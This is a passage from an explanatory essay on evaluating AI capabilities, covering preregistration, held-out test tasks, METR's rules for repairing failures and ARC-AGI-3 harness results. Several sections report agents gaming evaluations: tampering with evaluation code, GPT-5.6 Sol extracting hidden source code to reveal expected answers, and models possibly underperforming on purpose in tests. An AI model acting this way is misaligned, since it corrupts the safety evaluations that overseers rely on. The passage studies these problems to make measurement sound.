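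If a team approves its plan before it has access to the model, the plan can contain the starting configuration and the procedure, but not the final configuration, which the team will develop by testing the model. Writing a draft report forces the team to decide which figure will go first while the tables are still empty. But outsiders can't check the plan without a public, dated record, which the definition doesn't mention.

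*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) divides preregistration into two phases. Before training a model, researchers record the question, the outcome they want to predict, how they will construct and filter the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare. After validation, but before testing, they record the final model and its settings, whether they have accessed the test data, and any changes to the first plan. An evaluator could complete the first phase before elicitation and the second after freezing the configuration.

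The choice of success measure can matter as much as the choice of model. In earlier work on predicting how often people would share a social media post, Hofman and others found that a model could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would be shared at least ten times, but explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. Few posts reach ten shares, so a model can score well on the first measure by nearly always predicting that a post won't.

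Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the registration forms in 90-minute sessions while predicting depression among teenagers from survey answers. One student had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average and kept to it despite later preferring the most common value. Five of the six saw benefits in registration. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data in ways that could invalidate the result unless they reported everything. With six students and no comparison group, the study can't show how much bias registration prevents, but it suggests that people can fill in a form without understanding its purpose.

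Gelman and Loken said preregistration hardly seemed possible for most of their own research, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at data. Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest an open-ended study followed by a preregistered replication. Nosek, Spies and Motyl did this with an experiment on perception and political attitudes. Based on their first result, they estimated that the replication had more than a 99% chance of success, but it failed, with a p-value of 0.59. Evaluators can use the same structure by first doing elicitation on development tasks, where they are free to learn from transcripts, and then running a preregistered final scoring.

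### Evaluations that researchers preregistered

Several teams preregistered evaluations in 2026. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) preregistered its evaluation before the models it would test existed. The team first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, it registered the protocol and the rules for which future models would qualify, covering providers, model type and exclusions. The confirmatory test used the first model to qualify, Grok 4.20, and exploratory follow-ups used five later models. The team therefore could not have tuned the protocol to Grok 4.20's results or picked a more convenient model afterwards.

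*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) is a precedent for registering a procedure first and a configuration later. Before a pilot study, the researchers registered the candidate settings, the selection criteria and the budget. A program then read the final settings from the pilot results, and the researchers registered those settings before seeing any responses from the confirmation stage. They filed both registrations with OSF, a service that stores dated research plans.

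Software can help enforce a plan. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan a year of experiments, the formal run would not start unless 167 files matched their recorded hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used a similar check, but its plan had no rule for a run that kept failing, as one of the 15 planned runs did. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote in their log of deviations that another failure would count as missing data, and they followed that rule when the run failed again.

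In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the researchers fixed the tasks and also held out whole models. They could not use those models for debugging, and if they repaired the harness after running it on a held-out model, that model would no longer count as held out.

Registering a configuration before the run is not always enough to make the test confirmatory. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for agents, the researchers registered several additions before running them but after they knew earlier results on the same items. They therefore do not claim a confirmatory design for those additions.

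Researchers can also depart from a registered plan, but registration lets readers see when they do. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether language models leave out clinical information, includes a table of registered tests, tests as run and deviations. One registered test excluded empty answers, but the researchers scored GPT-5.2's empty answers. The table also reports that five of the six models pass under the registered rule and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). Without the registration, readers might not have known that GPT-5.2's result depended on how the researchers handled empty answers.

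*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) deviated further from its plan, as its confirmatory run used a different agent and measured a different outcome. The researchers reported that run as a null result on a narrower question, then completed a run that followed the plan for all three registered models.

### A sample preregistration

The server team has 70 development machines, 30 for validation and 50 held out. Before running the model on any of them, it could register the following:

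| Part A | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What share of faults like these can the model repair after this much elicitation? |
| Model | Exact version, provider and reasoning effort. If the version changes before final scoring ends, the evaluation stops. |
| Tasks | Hashes of the three randomly drawn task lists |
| Starting configuration | Hash of one file containing the prompt, scaffold code and settings |
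| Budget | At most 20 iterations and 21 candidates, all scored on the development machines |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the budget runs out, or earlier if two readers find no set-up failures in the latest transcripts |
| Selection rule | Run the five best candidates once on the validation machines. The highest score wins, and a tie goes to the earlier candidate. |
| Permitted held-out scorings | None while anyone can still change the configuration |
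| Final scoring | Three runs per machine with the frozen configuration, and three with the starting configuration |
| Main result | The frozen configuration's average success rate over 150 attempts, with a 95% interval that allows for repeated attempts on the same machine |
| Reruns | Only if a machine fails to start or the provider returns an error. Someone who can't see whether the repair succeeded decides from the error log. After two reruns, the attempt counts as a failure. |
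| Exclusions | Only machines on which a known correct repair fails the checking script. Someone outside the team checks this before final scoring. The report also gives the score with excluded machines counted as failures. |
| Deviations | Dated entries in a file that the team can add to but not edit. Each gives the reason, whether the team had seen any final results, and the result under the original rule where possible. |

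After validation and before final scoring, the team adds a second part:

| Part B | Entry |
|---|---|
| Frozen configuration | Hash of the complete file |
| Work done | 17 iterations and 18 candidates. The team stopped because the readers found no more set-up failures. |
| Access to held-out tasks | Nobody who revised the configuration has seen them |
| Changes to part A | Two validation runs per candidate instead of one, decided before any validation scores came in |

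With a true success rate of 50% and the same share of run-to-run luck as before, the main result has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which preregistration does not reduce.

The configuration hash doesn't cover the model itself, which may run on a provider's servers. The Network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example by limiting how much text it can take in. The team could therefore repeat a few development tasks just before final scoring to check whether the model's behavior has changed.

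Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could simply save dated versions of their forms in a code repository. This takes little effort, but the owner of a private repository can usually change its dates, so a registry run by someone else gives outsiders better evidence. A registry can also help show whether a team registered several plans and published only one.

If the team later finds a mistake in the plan, it should leave the original file unchanged and record the correction separately. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) has the same rule against editing a registered file after running experiments.

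### When a fixed configuration suits a model badly

The main objection to fixing a configuration in advance is that a new model may need a different one. The Network accepts this when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because poor results with one prompt are weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found something similar for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Using several prompts helped consistently, but the best way to present a task depended on the model's size.

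ARC Prize originally tested every model on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of games without instructions, with the same simple harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and made the change after seeing low ones, but it says the two settings are standard in its own products, so it didn't invent them for these games.

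In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a provider designed for its own model, which for Astra means preserving its private reasoning and compressing long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the Semi-Private games:

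| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best of six for each harness and come from different levels of reasoning effort. With both harnesses at the maximum level, the gap is 35.9 points. ARC Prize published all twelve scores, so readers can see how much the results depend on the level chosen.

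The gap is between two configurations on the same games, so it is not evidence of overfitting, which would appear as a gap between old tasks and new ones. By contrast, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game environment the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness contained strategies for particular games, whereas preserving reasoning and compressing a history are useful in any long task.

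The Standard harness measures how well models from different companies perform with the same minimal interface, not how well each performs with the memory features designed for it. Both are reasonable to measure, but scores from one setup should not be compared with scores from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses and labels them.

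An evaluator who wants to know what each model can do can answer the objection by fixing the procedure instead of the configuration. One option is to register a rule that gives each model its own settings, such as "use the provider's recommended method for retaining reasoning". The evaluator can apply this rule without seeing any scores, and it would have avoided the problem OpenAI described. ARC Prize's testing policy already adapts some settings, providing for a new configuration for each model with its own reasoning levels and token limits. The other option is to give every model the same elicitation budget, stopping rule and selection rule, as in the server team's plan, and let the resulting configurations differ.

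Giving every model the same budget may still favour models from a company whose earlier models the engineers know well. If the budget runs out while set-up failures remain, the registered result is an unbiased score for the chosen configuration, but it probably understates what the model can do. The team should report that result and say why it stopped. It can then register a second round with a larger budget and new held-out tasks.

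## When repairing or tuning on the test tasks is justified

Even a careful plan can miss a fault in the set-up. Suppose the server team freezes its configuration, runs it on the 50 held-out machines, and then discovers that the scaffold still cuts off some fault descriptions. The team must then either report a score for a broken set-up or repair the error and so change the configuration in response to held-out results, which the freeze ruled out.

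Evaluators sometimes make such discoveries late. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the researchers found a flaw in one scaffold only after they had finished evaluating the agent. They also found that conflicting instructions sometimes led models to submit their reasons for not answering as their answer, which lowered their accuracy.

### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's elicitation guidelines from 2024 include rules for repairs during the final test. METR wants the score to show what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without making the evaluator do all that work first. The evaluator therefore does some basic elicitation, looks at the remaining failures, and treats them according to how easily more work would remove them:

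| Failure | How to recognise it | During development | During the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would work for nearly all kinds of task | Fix it | Fix it and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | Try in good faith to improve it | Leave it |
| Tradeoff | An obvious fix here might cause problems on other kinds of task | Work on it, or decide to patch it wherever it occurs | Patch it only if the evaluator decided to during development |

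Bugs are always spurious under these rules. A bad habit of the model, such as stopping to ask for approval, is spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it. The habit should also recur and mostly push the model in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard tasks are. A model that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates difficulty doesn't meet this condition.

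METR had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall naturally into these three groups, or that each group responds to further work as expected. In its evaluation of GPT-4o, METR classified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs and judged 78 to be spurious, 68 real and 6 tradeoffs. Based on these labels, the guidelines would have let an evaluator repair the spurious failures, about half of the total, during a final test.

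METR also tried a repair on ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. It returned each run to the point of the mistake, sampled new actions until one avoided it, and let the agent continue. Four runs then succeeded. The guidelines also allow counting such failures as successes, but that would have credited the model with ten successes instead of four. Rerunning or patching is therefore safer.

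Three of the six runs that still failed got stuck repeating an action. The guidelines list repetitive behaviour among the spurious failures, so an evaluator could have kept patching. But each patch makes the result depend more on which failures the evaluator chooses to correct.

### Four hard cases

The truncated fault descriptions are a clear case of spurious failure, since passing on the whole text helps with any long description. The team should rerun every affected task, not only the failures. Suppose the scaffold cut off the descriptions for 12 of the 50 held-out machines, and the model repaired 3 of those anyway. If the team reruns only the 9 failures, each gets a second chance to succeed by luck, while the 3 successes can't become failures. Rerunning all 12 removes this advantage, and the team can identify them by description length without looking at the results.

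The team made this repair after seeing held-out results, so it should log the change and report the score before and after. The team would have made the same repair whichever machine had revealed the fault, so the repair can't fit the scaffold to particular machines and does little harm.

A token limit that stops a run too early is harder to classify. If someone typed 20,000 instead of 200,000, METR would call the early stop an infrastructure bug, and the team could correct the limit and rerun. If the model ran out of tokens because it checked every step carefully, METR would call it a tradeoff, since the same care may help on other tasks. A model that misjudges how many tokens its plans need, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, has a real weakness. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, similarly separates infrastructure failures from the agent's own,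 and scores a run as unsuccessful if the agent used up its budget through its own behaviour.

The team may also have chosen a low limit on purpose and regretted it later. Raising the limit then changes what the evaluation measures, for example from what the model can do with 30 commands to what it can do with 100. It is better to check during development whether the limit affects the results. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a higher limit was unlikely to help.

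When a browsing tool fails to display part of one website, METR's guidelines class the apparent bug as a tradeoff, because extra code for that page may not help with other sites and can overfit the tool to the test tasks. A failure that the team could fix by correcting how the tool displays buttons on every site would instead count as spurious under the guidelines.

During the final test, METR's guidelines don't allow hints that help with only one task, because such hints correct real failures. The guidelines do allow facts that would be useful in every prompt, such as the current date or how the tools work. The server team could therefore tell the model that its file editor needs full path names, but not that the mail queue on machine 31 is full.

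A similar rule can keep hints out of other repairs. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), METR's first large report on agents, was meant to measure what models could do, not what they were willing to do. When an agent refused a task, the overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task." They were not allowed to add anything helpful, such as a possible next step.

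Successes can be spurious too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists agents tampering with the evaluation code as a cause of overestimation, and refusals scored as failures as a cause of underestimation. METR's guidelines are stricter about correcting successes than failures, because a developer who wanted a low score could declare many successes spurious. Under these guidelines, an evaluator should alter and rerun a task with a apparently spurious success only if a clear bug made the task differ from its specification, or if a new test with people shows that it has become significantly easier.

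This strictness makes gaming harder, but it also means that repairs mostly raise the score. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reviewed failed runs, identified seven faulty tasks and recalculated the result without them. It called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failures. Searching all the transcripts would be fairer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) presents programs that look for broken tools, which can cause undeserved failures, and for leaked information that lets a model pass without doing the task.

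### The argument from a determined user

All these repairs leave real weaknesses alone. In risk assessment, there is an argument for going further and tuning freely on the test tasks:

1. The evaluation should bound what a determined user could achieve with the model.
2. A determined user can keep revising prompts and tools on the real target until something works.
3. An evaluator who tunes on the test tasks is doing what that user would do.
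4. The tuned score therefore measures the relevant capability, and a held-out score would understate it.

The first premise fits current safety practice. METR's guidelines note that users of a widely available model may try many approaches, and that someone who steals a model can also fine-tune it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which ties the resources for elicitation to those available to the actors in its threat models. The review credits the developer for this but asks for more detail about those resources.

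To bound what such users could do, an evaluator must be at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses "human-bounding elicitation" to mean elicitation in which a red team plays the part of the attackers. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is larger than the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. A red team cannot match the whole open-source community, but it can read the same published methods as a lone attacker.

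This comparison is valid only while the model and the methods for using it stay the same. If the model runs on secure servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond to a worrying result, but it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Redwood Research separately addresses the possibility that a model deliberately does worse in tests than in use. Revising prompts may not uncover this, even if the red team closely imitates a human attacker.

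The second premise depends on whether the user can recognise success and try again. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that success is usually obvious in computer security. They also distinguish targets that a user can reset or copy from those where earlier attempts leave a lasting effect, such as a locked account. In one experiment, they used eight hours on a high-end graphics processor to improve an agent's performance on security puzzles written for school students by more than 40% relative to the starting agent.

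If the target can't be reset, the user has to improve the agent on other material and then make a single attempt. This is the same sequence as development followed by a held-out test, so the held-out score is closer to what the user would achieve.

If the user can retry freely, lucky successes add to the danger. A model that repairs a server one time in five has an 89% chance of repairing it at least once in ten independent attempts on identical copies. An evaluator can measure this directly by reporting the share of targets on which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best average score among twenty tuned configurations is a poor substitute, because it is partly luck and doesn't show how many attempts a user would need.

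Success can also be hard to recognise. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every test case but very rarely passed manual review. A user who relied on the tests would have stopped revising too early. Similarly, the person repairing a server may see that the website loads and not notice that the nightly backups have stopped.

The third premise fails if the evaluator knows more than the user would. The server engineers built the faults, so their hints may reflect what they already knew rather than what the model can work out. Wei and colleagues allowed no outside help in their experiments, partly because help would have made it unclear how much of the risk came from the model.

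Even when tuning on the test tasks closely resembles what a user would do, the result applies only to the targets in the test. A configuration tuned on 50 machines shows that someone could get the model to repair some of them. A user with a different machine would have to tune it again, perhaps with less success. To find out how often a determined user would succeed, the team could take 50 new machines, allow 20 revisions on each, and count how many the model eventually repairs. The results from ARC-AGI-3 suggest that such adaptation can help a great deal, but this test would measure whether it works on new machines.

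Evaluation tasks are also only proxies for the harm itself. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer identifies the easiest ways the model could contribute to an attack, chooses proxy tasks that require the same skills, and shows that the model does badly on them. The developer also has to show that the tasks are good proxies. Heavy tuning can make them worse proxies, because a trick that works only in the test environment raises the score without making the model more dangerous.

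### What an inflated score can still support

Evaluators who argue that a model lacks an ability need a low score to support their case. Tuning on the test tasks can inflate the score, which makes that case harder to make. Kinniment and colleagues relied on this reasoning in METR's 2023 report. They tested four agents based on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks related to whether a model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. They disclosed that some of these tasks overlapped with the tasks they had used to develop the scaffold. They had also improved the browsing tool with four tasks in mind, including one of the 12, which was to list the day's ten most-read BBC articles.

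The agents still completed only the easiest tasks, and only one of the four completed the BBC task. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that a possible overestimate of the agents' abilities did not matter for judging whether they were close to the danger threshold, because the agents failed many of the tasks. But an overestimate would make the examples of competent behaviour less informative. The researchers thought a large overestimate was unlikely outside browsing, because most of their changes had been bug fixes or general advice, and because the agents seemed to do about as well on new tasks in an informal comparison.

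If tuning has inflated a score that is still below a danger threshold, the configuration's true success rate is also below the threshold. If the inflated score is above the threshold, the true rate could be above or below it.

Selection inflates scores on average, but sampling noise can still make an individual score too low. The server team's original 54% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so its 95% range extends to about 68%. This supports a claim that the configuration repairs fewer than 70% of such machines, but claiming fewer than 60% would also require an estimate of the selection bias.

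A low score also does not rule out that the model would do better with a better scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues stressed that their results did not put an upper limit on the risk from any model, because other people might build better agents from it or fine-tune it. METR reached a similar conclusion about o1-preview. A team that wants to show that a model is not yet dangerous therefore has a good reason to tune on the test tasks. Staying below the threshold after extensive tuning on them is stronger evidence of inability than a low score after little elicitation.

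METR used this reasoning in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. It then recalculated the horizon with rules more generous to the model:

| Scoring rule | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Same, without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
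| Cheating counts as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success, without the faulty tasks | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR considered even the last figure far from concerning. Its 95% range extended to 17.4 hours, and METR thought even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The more generous rules probably overstated the model's ability, which made the conclusion of low risk more secure.

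The same tuning is a problem when the score comes out high, because a developer may hold back a harmless model. Inflated scores can also distort trends. Suppose models' true time horizon doubles from 2 hours to 4 in seven months, but extra tuning on the test tasks inflates the second figure by 28%, to 5.1 hours. The doubling time would then appear to be about five months, and forecasts based on it would predict dangerous abilities too early.

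The trend would not change if both figures were too high by the same proportion. When METR removed the seven faulty tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so the comparison did not change. An evaluator who tunes on the test tasks for a new model would need to do the same for older models before comparing them.

### Reporting a held-out score beside a tuned one

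A team can report both a held-out score and a tuned score if it measures the held-out score first. The server team could score its frozen configuration on the held-out machines and record the result. It could then tune on those machines as a determined user might, and report the second score with the number of revisions and attempts.

The two scores help with different claims. If the differences from the danger threshold are too large to be noise, the team could read them as follows:

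| Held-out score | Tuned score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Below the threshold | The model is probably not yet capable, if the elicitation was thorough |
| Below the threshold | Above the threshold | Users who can practise on their target may be dangerous, so the team should test the tuning process on new targets |
| Above the threshold | Above the threshold | The model is capable on new tasks of this kind |

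In the second case, a cautious developer might add safeguards while waiting for the further test. Published comparisons with other models should still use the held-out score, unless those models received the same tuning.

Reporting several scores can also leave a model's capability uncertain. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 95% range for the 71-hour estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge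 that the model was not far ahead of others.
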